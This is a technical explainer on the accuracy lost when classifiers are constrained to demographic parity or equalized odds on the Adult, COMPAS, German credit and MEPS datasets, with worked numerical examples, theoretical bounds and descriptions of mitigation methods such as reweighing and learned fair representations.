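# The accuracy cost of demographic parity and equalized odds on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and MEPS

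## The two constraints and the four datasets

Group fairness is the part of machine learning that studies how a model's predictions differ between groups of people, and how to reduce those differences. A characteristic that defines the groups, usually sex, race or age, is called a sensitive attribute. Most of the work concerns binary classification, in which a model assigns each person to one of two classes, such as whether they will repay a loan. A model trained only for accuracy tends to reproduce the group differences in its training data. A constraint can make its predictions more similar across groups, but usually lowers its accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the constraint, how strictly it is applied, and the data.

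Demographic parity and equalized odds are the two constraints that researchers impose most often. Demographic parity equalizes the share of each group that gets a positive prediction, and equalized odds equalizes error rates across groups. Much of the evidence on how much they reduce accuracy comes from Adult, COMPAS, German credit and MEPS, four tabular datasets with one row per person and one column per characteristic. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), for instance, evaluates its method on exactly these four.

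### Error rates and the two constraints

Every person in such a dataset has a recorded label, positive or negative, and the model adds a prediction. Four counts describe how the two line up. True positives (TP) have a positive label and a positive prediction; false negatives (FN) have a positive label and a negative prediction. Among people with a negative label, false positives (FP) got a positive prediction and true negatives (TN) a negative one. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, give the standard rates:

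- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

Write A for the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, Y for the recorded label and Ŷ for the prediction. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The recorded label does not appear in this formula. A lender could satisfy it by approving the best applicants in one group and random applicants in the other. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count this as the main disadvantage of the constraint. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016, compares only people with the same label:

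P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

For y = 1, the equation means that both groups have the same true positive rate, and for y = 0, that they have the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity is a weaker constraint that requires only equal true positive rates.

A small example shows how the two constraints can differ. A lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. The last column shows group B after the lender approves 21 more of its applicants, of whom 3 would repay.

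| | Group A | Group B | Group B with 21 more approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 | 19 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| False positives | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| True negatives | 45 | 72 | 54 |
| Share with a positive prediction | 45% | 24% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Correct predictions | 85 | 88 | 73 |

The first two columns satisfy equalized odds exactly, but their positive rates differ by 21 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. The first and third columns satisfy demographic parity because their positive rates match, but their true positive rates differ by 15 points and their false positive rates by 22.5.

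If b is a group's base rate, its share of positive predictions is TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b). When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their shares differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, which in the example is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. So if base rates differ, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only when TPR equals FPR, and then its predictions carry no information about the label.

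### What an accuracy cost is

The accuracy cost is the unconstrained model's accuracy minus the constrained model's accuracy, in percentage points, at a stated remaining gap between the groups. The unconstrained model is a classifier trained for predictive performance with no fairness constraint.

The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on its slack, the gap it still permits. Zero slack means exact equality. Suppose the lender's first model was the unconstrained one, right for 173 of 200 applicants, or 86.5%. With the 21 extra approvals, accuracy drops to 79%, so demographic parity lowers it by 7.5 points. But the lender could also stop at 10 extra approvals, 2 of them to people who would repay. Accuracy is then 83.5%, a loss of 3 points, and a gap of 11 points remains. Someone who reads only "3 points" in one paper and "7.5 points" in another might conclude that the first method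 is better, when both figures came from the same lender closing different amounts of the gap. A full report would give the accuracy-disparity frontier, the highest accuracy reached at each level of remaining gap.

A method can also lower accuracy without closing any gap. *AIM* (2024), a study of how to find and correct biased training samples, reports a run on Adult of a method that re-encodes the data to hide the sensitive attribute, here sex. Accuracy fell from 84.42% to 80.83%, while the study's measure of group unfairness rose from 11.6 to 13.5. That rise is well within the spread across repeated runs, so it doesn't show that the method made unfairness worse, but there's no sign of improvement on that measure either. The accuracy loss is 3.6 percentage points, which the study's table lists as 4.3% because it divides the loss by the starting accuracy.

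A model that predicts the larger class for everyone satisfies both constraints perfectly, and its accuracy equals that class's share of the data. On Adult that share is 75.2%, about nine points below the 84.4% accuracy of the uncorrected network in *AIM*. A method that loses more than those nine points is less accurate than the constant prediction. On MEPS the larger class makes up 82.8% of the data, so plain accuracy barely distinguishes a useful model from a useless one. Some studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (1 − FPR). A constant prediction scores 50% on this measure regardless of the class shares.

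### Different measures of the remaining gap

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people given a positive prediction. The sign convention varies between papers, which is harmless if the reader knows which one is used. Le Quy and colleagues subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the other group's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, subtract in the opposite order and then take the absolute value.

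Many papers divide one group's positive rate by the other's instead of subtracting, and call the result "disparate impact". This ratio is more troublesome than the difference, partly because papers disagree about which group's rate is the numerator. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, use the disadvantaged group's rate as the numerator and note that values under 0.8 usually count as unfair. Waller and colleagues use it as the denominator. The lender's first model scores 0.53 by the first convention and 1.88 by the second. A ratio also can't be converted into a difference without the underlying rates. Positive rates of 2% and 4% differ by 2 points, as do rates of 78% and 80%, but the first pair has a ratio of 0.5 and the second 0.975. Where positive predictions are rare, as they tend to be on MEPS, a model can look nearly fair by the difference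 and very unfair by the ratio.

Equalized odds involves two differences between groups, one in the true positive rate (TPR) and one in the false positive rate (FPR). The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two. Other studies add or average them, and one common version keeps their signs when averaging, so they can cancel. One run in a MEPS tutorial from AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, shows how much the results can differ. It uses Prejudice Remover, a training method that penalizes dependence on the sensitive attribute. On the validation data, the TPR was 0.117 higher for non-White people than for White people. The tutorial prints a signed average of 0.025, which implies that the FPR was 0.066 lower for non-White people.

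| How the two differences are combined | Value in the same run |
|---|---|
| Signed average (AIF360) | 0.025 |
| Average of absolute values (Chen and colleagues) | 0.092 |
| Larger absolute value (equalized odds gap) | 0.117 |
| Sum of absolute values (Le Quy and colleagues) | 0.184 |

The model is the same in every row. The sum runs from 0 to 2 and is always twice the absolute average, so either can be calculated from the other. The maximum lies between them, and calculating it requires the two separate differences. The signed average is the least trustworthy, because a value near zero can mean either equal error rates or two large differences in opposite directions.

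### The datasets

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counts the datasets used in more than 500 articles on fairness. Adult was the most common, with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German credit with 35. MEPS is less common, but it comes ready to load in the AIF360 toolkit. Three of the seven datasets listed in the toolkit's founding paper, *AI Fairness 360* (2018), are versions of MEPS.

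The table describes the AIF360 versions of the datasets. The row counts and class shares come from Chen and colleagues. The class shares agree with the ratios that Le Quy and colleagues report for the first three datasets, and with the 17.2% positive rate that *AIM* reports for MEPS.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German credit | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | US Current Population Survey | Court and jail records, Broward County, Florida | Regional bank in southern Germany | US medical expenditure survey, panel 19 |
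| Year | 1994 | 2013–2014 | 1973–1975 | 2015 |
| Rows after cleaning | 45,222 | 6,167 | 1,000 | 15,830 |
| Positive label | Income above $50,000 | Rearrest within two years | Good credit | Ten or more units of care in a year |
| Share of positives | 24.8% | 45.5% | 70.0% | 17.2% |
| Customary sensitive attributes | Sex, race, sometimes age | Race, sex | Sex, age | Race |
| Base rate per group | Men 31%, women 11% | Higher for Black than for White defendants | Over 25: 72.8%; 25 or under: 57.9%. Men 72.3%, women 64.8% | Non-White rate is 0.49 times the White rate |
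| Favourable outcome | High income | No rearrest | Good credit | High use of care |

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker gave Adult to the public UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. Each row is one respondent to the March 1994 survey, and the task is to use attributes such as age, education, occupation and working hours to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The base rates by sex, 31% for men and 11% for women, come from Chen and colleagues. Because men make up about two thirds of the rows, these rates imply an overall rate of about 24%, which is close to the actual one. Most studies that use race reduce it to White and non-White, which puts 86% of people in the White group. Studies that use age often compare people between 25 and 60 with everyone younger or older.

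COMPAS is named after a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe developed to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica compiled the data for its 2016 audit of the tool by matching the scores of defendants in Broward County with their criminal and jail records. The label shows whether police arrested the defendant again within two years, not whether the defendant committed another crime. Le Quy and colleagues find a higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. In their cleaned data, 51% of defendants are Black, 34% are White, and 81% are men.

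In German credit, the label records whether a borrower paid every instalment on time. The data include only people to whom the bank had granted a loan, and bad credits are more common in the data than they were among the bank's customers, so the 70% does not estimate how many Germans repaid their loans in the 1970s. Le Quy and colleagues report that 27.2% of people over 25 and 42.1% of the rest were bad customers, as were 27.7% of men and 35.2% of women. Subtracting these shares from 100% gives the base rates, whose ratio by age is 0.795, just under the usual 0.8 threshold. The figures by sex are unreliable because of a coding error in the source.

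The dataset is also very small. If a study holds back 30% of the rows for testing, as Chen and colleagues do, about 57 of the 300 test rows will be for people aged 25 or under. Changing one prediction then moves that group's positive rate by almost two percentage points.

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) is a set of public surveys that *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) describes as nationally representative of the US civilian population outside institutions. AIF360 adds up a person's office visits, outpatient visits, emergency room visits, nights in hospital and home health visits over the year. The label is positive if the total is at least ten, which is roughly the average. The toolkit's "White" group contains only non-Hispanic White people, and everyone else is "Non-White". The ratio of base rates in the table comes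 from IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets*, a set of loading functions for AIF360 data.

### Which prediction is good news

In Adult, German credit and MEPS, the positive label is also the favourable one. This is less obvious for Adult, because nobody receives anything for a high predicted income. In the AIF360 tutorial's setting for MEPS, the model selects people for extra care management, so a positive prediction brings help. In COMPAS, a positive prediction marks someone as a likely repeat offender, so the negative label is the favourable one.

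Le Quy and colleagues keep rearrest as the positive class, while AIF360, Hirzel and Feffer, and Chen and colleagues make "no rearrest" the favourable class. The choice doesn't affect accuracy. It doesn't affect the size of the demographic parity gap either, because a model that flags 30% of a group clears the other 70%. For equalized odds, switching the positive class swaps the differences in TPR and FPR and reverses their signs, so the maximum, sum and average of their absolute values are unchanged.

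Equal opportunity depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If rearrest is the positive class, it compares people whom police arrested again, and if the coding is reversed, it compares those whom they did not. The ratio between the groups' rates also changes. If a model flags 30% of one group and 20% of the other, the smaller rate divided by the larger is 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The same model clears 70% and 80%, which gives a ratio of 0.875, above the threshold.

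The choice of favourable outcome also determines which group a toolkit treats as privileged. For COMPAS, IBM's code treats White people and women as privileged. A comment in the code expresses some unease about classifying women this way, because the original COMPAS tool predicted worse outcomes for them after controlling for other factors.

### Same name, different data

Two papers that report results on COMPAS may use different samples and predict different outcomes. ProPublica released 7,214 rows. Its filter, which among other things requires that the COMPAS screening took place within 30 days of the arrest, leaves 6,172, and AIF360 drops five more because of missing values. Keeping only Black and White defendants reduces the 6,172 to 5,278. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) also keeps only these two groups, but it has 5,875 rows and predicts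 violent recidivism, a much rarer outcome. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the two-year sample and ends up with 6,216 rows. In its comparison of Black and White defendants, the correction lowers the average rearrest rate from 47% to 38%, which makes always predicting no rearrest nine points more accurate.

The columns also vary. IBM's preprocessed version of COMPAS has five inputs (sex, race, age band, number of prior offences in three bands, and degree of the charge), while the unprocessed file has 51 columns. A model with fewer inputs will probably be less accurate before any fairness constraint is applied, so it has less accuracy to lose.

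Studies that use Adult differ mainly in how they handle the 3,620 rows with missing values. Many researchers drop them, which reduces the dataset from 48,842 rows to 45,222. Others keep them, and some don't report what they did. German credit always has 1,000 rows but circulates in several encodings. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), a collection of fairness datasets, lists three of them separately, including a corrected release under the name South German Credit.

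MEPS varies the most. The survey follows successive panels of respondents, and AIF360 offers panels 19 and 20 with 2015 data and panel 21 with 2016 data. These have 16,578, 18,849 and 17,052 rows before cleaning. Chen and colleagues use the 15,830 cleaned rows of panel 19, while *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) uses panel 21. AIF360 also attaches a survey weight to each person by default, so two studies can get different base rates from the same rows if only one applies the weights. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses a larger extract, with 49,075 rows and three groups: Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and non-White. Its threshold is also ten, but it counts hospital stays where AIF360 counts nights, so a person with one ten-night stay and no other care is a high user in AIF360's version and a low user in this one.

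## The smallest accuracy cost that each constraint allows

Some of the accuracy that a constrained model loses is due to the method that enforces the constraint. The rest is unavoidable, because even the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint may be less accurate than the best one without it. The unavoidable loss depends only on the data, through the sizes of the groups, their base rates, and how well the inputs predict the label in each group, so a researcher can estimate it before training any constrained model. For demographic parity, a researcher can make a rough estimate from just two base rates and the size of the smaller group.

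### The cost for a perfect predictor

A model whose predictions match the recorded label for everyone has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds without losing any accuracy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, count this as an advantage of equalized odds over demographic parity. The same model violates demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ, because the share of each group that gets a positive prediction equals that group's base rate.

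Adult shows how much accuracy is at stake. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put the base rates at 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, and men's share of the rows at 67.3%. Let q be the share of positive predictions that both groups get under demographic parity. If q lies between the two base rates, the model is wrong about at least 0.310 − q of the men and q − 0.113 of the women, so its overall error is at least

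0.673 × (0.310 − q) + 0.327 × (q − 0.113).

There are more men than women, so the error rate falls as q rises, and it is smallest at q = 0.310, where it equals 0.327 × 0.197 = 0.064. To reach parity with the fewest errors, the classifier leaves the men's predictions unchanged and gives positive predictions to another 19.7% of women, all of whom have a low-income label. That produces about 2,900 errors among 45,222 people, or 6.4%. Lowering the men's rate to the women's would double the error rate to 13.3%.

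For any sensitive attribute with two groups, the smallest accuracy loss is the smaller group's share of the data times the difference in base rates. Any slack in the constraint reduces that difference by the same amount, so a slack of 0.05 lowers the Adult figure to 4.8%. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) proves a general version for any number of groups and classes.

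Every classifier that satisfies demographic parity by sex on Adult has a total error of at least 6.4%. That minimum is the accuracy cost only if the unconstrained model makes no errors.

### The Zhao and Gordon bound

Zhao and Gordon prove a closely related result about the two groups separately. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates.

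Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Each wrong prediction changes the number of positive predictions in a group by one, so the group's error rate is at least the distance between its share of positive predictions and its base rate. Under parity both groups have the same share, q, and the distances from q to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between them.

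At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. For men and women on Adult, half the difference is 9.85%. If a gap remains, the bound on the sum of the error rates becomes the difference in base rates minus that gap. No algorithm can go below this bound, and a constant prediction reaches it in the extreme case where the label and the group coincide. The prediction is then wrong about everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the error rates sum to exactly 1.

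However, the bound adds the two error rates without weighting them by group size, so a small group can have a very high error rate while overall accuracy barely changes. The bound also applies to the total error, not to the increase in error that the constraint causes. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal representation. A higher weight on the adversary penalizes the first network more for leaving information about sex in that representation.

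| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Even without the adversary, the groups' error rates sum to 27.5%, well above the 19.7% that the bound requires under exact parity, so the bound doesn't imply that this network has to lose any accuracy. The run with a weight of 5 loses 0.9 percentage points. For a perfect predictor, narrowing the gap from 19.7 to 3.2 points would reduce accuracy by 5.4 points.

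Much of the accuracy loss in the last row comes from the method, so that row doesn't show that a large loss is unavoidable either. Starting from the model with a weight of 5, someone who knows each person's sex could close the remaining 3.2-point gap by changing the predictions of 3.2% of the women. Those women are 1% of all people, so even if every change were a mistake, the error would rise only to about 17.6%. The network with a weight of 50 has an error of 20.1% and still hasn't reached parity.

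### The price of changing one decision

The perfect-predictor figure is too high for the network because it counts every changed prediction as a new error. Real inputs leave some uncertainty about the outcome. Two people with the same age, education and job may have different incomes, but a model given only those inputs has to make the same prediction for both.

Let p be the true probability that a person with certain inputs has a positive label. A positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − p and a negative one with probability p. The most accurate classifier predicts positive when p is above one half, and its chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If a constraint reverses the decision, the chance of error becomes the larger of the two. The difference is

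|p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|.

A reversal adds 0.8 errors on average at p = 0.9, 0.1 at p = 0.55, and none at p = 0.5. For a perfect predictor, p is always 0 or 1, so every reversal adds one error.

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) derive a more general form of this result that allows different weights for false positives and false negatives. The unconstrained classifier then uses a cut-off of c instead of one half. The cost of a constraint is an average over everyone, counting |p − c| for each person whose decision it reverses and zero for everyone else. At c = 0.5 their loss is half the ordinary error rate, so the accuracy cost of each reversal is twice |p − 0.5|, which is |2p − 1| as before.

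The next table applies this to two groups of 100 people each.

| True probability of a positive label | People in group A | People in group B | Cost of reversing one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 50 | 0.8 |

The base rates are 50% and 32%, so parity would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by half the 18-point difference, or 9 points. The best unconstrained classifier that sees only these probabilities predicts positive for 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and classifies 78% of each group correctly. Its gap of 30 points is much wider than the difference in base rates. But also predicting positive for the 30 people in group B whose probability is 0.4 closes the gap and adds only 30 × 0.2 = 6 expected errors among 200 people. Accuracy falls from 78% to 75%, a third of the loss for a perfect predictor.

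The contrast can be much larger. Menon and Williamson describe an example in which each person has a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the simplest case, people with x above 0 form one group and everyone else forms the other. If the label is positive exactly when x is above 0, label and group coincide, and parity lowers accuracy by 50 points. If the probability of a positive label instead rises with x along a logistic curve, from 27% at x = −1 to 73% at x = 1, the best unconstrained classifier makes the same predictions, and its parity gap is still 100 points. But parity now lowers accuracy by only 6.2 points, which is the sum of |2p − 1| over the reversals that restore parity with the least loss of accuracy. The loss is smaller because |2p − 1| is never above 0.46 for any single reversal. The uncertainty in the labels also limits the unconstrained classifier, which is only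 62% accurate.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many errors each changed prediction added in Zhao and Gordon's experiment. If the network had narrowed the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points only by giving more women positive predictions, it would have changed 5.1% of all predictions. It lost 0.9 points of accuracy, so each change would have added about 0.18 errors on average, which is the increase expected at a probability of 0.41. The real network surely changed other predictions too, but the estimate suggests that Adult contains many women close enough to the cut-off for parity to lower accuracy fairly little.

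### Where the cut-offs move

Reversing a prediction loses the least accuracy when the model's score is close to the cut-off. When the model knows each person's group, the most accurate way to reach parity is therefore to raise the cut-off for the group with more positive predictions and lower it for the other. The smaller group's cut-off should move further from one half, because changing that group's positive rate by one point takes fewer reversals, although each loses more accuracy. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) gives the exact rule for two classes, in which each cut-off moves by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. On Adult, the women's cut-off would move about twice as far as the men's. If the men's rose to 0.55, the women's would fall to about 0.40.

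Each reversal loses more accuracy as the cut-offs move further from one half. Menon and Williamson prove that, when the gap is a difference between rates, the minimum accuracy loss is a convex function of how strictly the constraint applies. Removing the first points of the gap therefore reduces accuracy least and removing the last reduces it most, so closing half the gap loses at most half as much accuracy as closing all of it. If the unconstrained model's gap is already within the permitted slack, the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy, a case that Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng also treat in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022).

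If a model is not allowed to use the sensitive attribute, its cut-off has to vary from person to person, depending on how likely the person is to belong to each group, given the other inputs. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this result to several sensitive attributes. If the other inputs reveal little about group membership, moving the cut-off affects both groups almost equally, but the unconstrained model's gap also tends to be small.

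### Why base rates are not enough

Demographic parity doesn't always reduce accuracy when base rates differ. Xian and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group has a positive label, and each person in the second has one with probability one half. With base rates of 100% and 50%, parity would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by 25 points. But predicting a positive label for everyone satisfies parity and is as accurate as any classifier can be on these data, because any prediction for the second group has a one-half chance of being right.

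In their other example, the base rates are equal but demographic parity still lowers accuracy. A third of the people in each group have a positive label. In the first group, the inputs identify these people exactly, while in the second, everyone has the same one-third probability of a positive label. The best unconstrained classifier therefore gives positive predictions to a third of the first group and nobody in the second. Giving positive predictions to a random third of the second group achieves parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. Each changed prediction reduces the expected number of correct predictions by |2/3 − 1| = 1/3. If the groups are equally large, overall accuracy falls by 1/18, or 5.6 points. The perfect-predictor formula gives zero here, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the accuracy loss for an imperfect model.

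A better estimate uses the scores of one unconstrained model in place of the true probabilities. The researcher first checks that the scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. The researcher then reverses the decisions whose reversal loses the least accuracy until the gap is small enough, and adds up the losses. Xian and colleagues show that, for two classes, the error rate of a classifier built this way exceeds the best possible rate by at most twice the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities. Nobody can observe that distance directly, and calibration is hard to check in a small group, so an estimate by age on German credit will be much rougher than one by sex on Adult.

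### Equalized odds in ROC space

The calculation for equalized odds is easier to follow on an ROC plot, which has the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Each cut-off on a model's score gives one point per group. As the cut-off falls, the point traces a curve from (0, 0), where everyone gets a negative prediction, to (1, 1), where everyone gets a positive one. The better the score separates the two labels, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, which only a perfect predictor reaches.

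A decision-maker can also choose at random between two cut-offs for each person, which makes any point on the straight line between the two corresponding points attainable. Each group therefore has a convex region of attainable rates. Exact equalized odds requires both groups to share a single point, which must lie in both regions. Hardt and colleagues conclude that at each FPR the highest attainable TPR is the lower of the two groups' values. If one group is harder to predict at every FPR, its curve limits both groups, and the model has to make less accurate predictions for the other group than it could.

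*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, randomizing the predictions of an informative model can always produce an informative model that satisfies equalized odds. The resulting model might still be less accurate than a constant prediction, especially if positive labels are rare.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. The score gives a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 10% in group A, and a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 20% in group B. The only other cut-offs approve everyone or nobody, so group B's region lies entirely inside group A's.

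| | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group A: accuracy | Group B: TPR, FPR | Group B: accuracy | Overall accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 80%, 10% | 85% | 70%, 20% | 75% | 80% | none |
| Slack of 0.05 | 75%, 15% | 80% | 70%, 20% | 75% | 77.5% | 2.5 points |
| Zero slack | 70%, 20% | 75% | 70%, 20% | 75% | 75% | 5 points |

With zero slack, the lender leaves group B's predictions unchanged and satisfies the constraint only by making group A's predictions worse. One way to do this is to follow the model for a random 71.4% of group A, then approve another 12.9% and reject the remaining 15.7% regardless of their scores. With a slack of 0.05, both of group A's rates can move five percentage points back toward their original values. This halves the accuracy loss, and the lender follows the model for 85.7% of the group. A slack of 0.1 would permit the original model.

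Since only group A loses accuracy, overall accuracy under zero slack falls by ten points times group A's share of the applicants, or 9 points if that share were 90%. The unconstrained model also approves 45% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity without losing accuracy. A perfect predictor with unequal base rates satisfies equalized odds without losing accuracy, but would lose accuracy under demographic parity.

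*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* gives a similar example, in which exact equality requires randomization but a slack of 0.05 lets each group sit on the edge of its own region without it. A linear program finds the best points in such cases. Equal opportunity also reduces accuracy less than equalized odds, because the two groups' points only need the same TPR. In the lender's case, group A could keep an FPR of 8.75% at a TPR of 70%, which reduces the accuracy loss from 5 points to about 2.2. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity needs no randomization if the curves are continuous.

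Equalized odds can reduce accuracy even when two groups have identical ROC curves. Accuracy for a group with base rate b is b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR), so lowering the FPR by one point raises accuracy as much as raising the TPR by (1 − b)/b points. On Adult, this ratio is 2.2 for men and 7.8 for women. An unconstrained model would therefore be most accurate with a lower FPR for women than for men. Equalized odds requires the same FPR and TPR for both groups, which lowers accuracy for at least one of them.

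*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimates the accuracy-disparity frontier for equalized odds on Adult and COMPAS, which is the highest accuracy possible at each gap in error rates between groups. If the error rates only have to be valid and sufficiently equal, that accuracy is close to 100% at every gap, as for a perfect predictor. Adding constraints that describe how much the inputs reveal about labels and groups lowers the estimate to a realistic level. The estimate is still an upper limit on the true frontier, and any working method gives a lower limit. On both datasets, two existing methods came close to the upper limit, so little of their accuracy loss was avoidable. The comparison trained and tested the methods on the same data to remove sampling error, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be on new people.

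The researchers also deleted input values at random, more often for women on Adult and for Black defendants on COMPAS. With up to 70% of the values missing for these groups and 10% for the others, the estimated frontier fell on both datasets. The labels and base rates had not changed, but the group with more missing data had become harder to predict, and equalized odds passed part of the resulting accuracy loss on to the other group.

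## How the constraints are enforced and where each method loses accuracy

A developer can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds by changing the data before training, what the model optimizes during training, or the predictions after training. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs isn't enough. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite found a similar level of unfairness without the attribute, because other inputs are correlated with it.

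The two groups of 100 people from the example on reversing decisions show how the methods differ. In group A, 30 people have a 0.9 probability of a positive label, 20 have 0.6, 20 have 0.4 and 30 have 0.1. In group B, 10 people have a probability of 0.9, 10 have 0.6, 30 have 0.4 and 50 have 0.1. The best unconstrained classifier is 78% accurate with a demographic parity gap of 30 points, and the best one that satisfies parity is 75% accurate. Parity itself therefore lowers accuracy by three points, and any further loss is due to the method.

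### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing makes some training examples count more than others. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from the share of the data that each combination of group and label would have if group and label were independent. The weight is this expected share divided by the observed share, as Holistic AI's *Reweighing*, a page of software documentation, sets out:

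weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Kamiran and Calders use a small dataset of ten job applicants, in which a company hired four of five men and two of five women. The formula gives these weights:

| | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, not hired | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, hired | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
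| Women, not hired | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes, the same as in the whole dataset, and no label has changed. If a learning algorithm can't use weights, the developer can duplicate and drop examples in the same proportions.

Each example's weight is its label's share of the whole dataset divided by that label's share of the example's group. On Adult, the weights are about 2.2 for high-income women, 0.85 for low-income women, 0.8 for high-income men and 1.1 for low-income men.

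Accuracy falls because training now minimizes a weighted count of errors, while a study's accuracy figure counts everyone equally. If w₊ and w₋ are a group's weights for positive and negative labels, a flexible model that has group as an input will predict positive when the probability of a positive label is above w₋ / (w₊ + w₋). On Adult, that cut-off is 0.58 for men and 0.28 for women. Both cut-offs move from 0.5 in the right direction for parity, but the size of the move depends only on the base rates, because the method never measures the gap in the model's predictions.

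In the two-group example, reweighing moves the cut-off to 0.59 for group A and 0.404 for group B. The 30 people in group B at 0.4 are just below their cut-off, so no prediction changes and the whole 30-point gap remains. If their probability had been 0.41, the gap would have closed. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reports that reweighing often left a substantial gap in tests that included Adult and COMPAS. Liang, Hsieh and Lee refine the weights with a linear program that also accounts for the other inputs.

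### Learned fair representations

A learned fair representation replaces each person's inputs with new numbers that contain as little information as possible about the person's group. Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced the method in 2013. Their version describes each person by how close they are to each of a small set of prototypes, which are artificial typical cases. Training adjusts the prototypes so that both groups have similar average closeness to each one, while the new numbers can still be used to approximate the original inputs and predict the label.

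If the representation is independent of the group, every model that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity. This helps organizations that share data with others who will train their own models. For equalized odds, the representation has to be independent of the group among people with the same label.

This independence is stricter than demographic parity because it requires equal shares for every decision that anyone could base on the representation, not just for one yes-or-no decision. In the example, 30 people in group A have a probability of 0.9, but only 10 in group B do, so a representation that kept all four probability levels apart would reveal something about a person's group. To be independent, it has to merge some people at 0.9 with people at lower levels, and no later model can separate them again. Using few prototypes loses more detail, because people close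 to the same prototypes get nearly the same score.

The penalty's strength is also hard to set. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, the highest weight on the adversary added 3.5 points of error but barely narrowed the gap. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Zemel's method reached small equalized odds gaps on US census data but lost a lot of accuracy.

### Constraints on the weights during training

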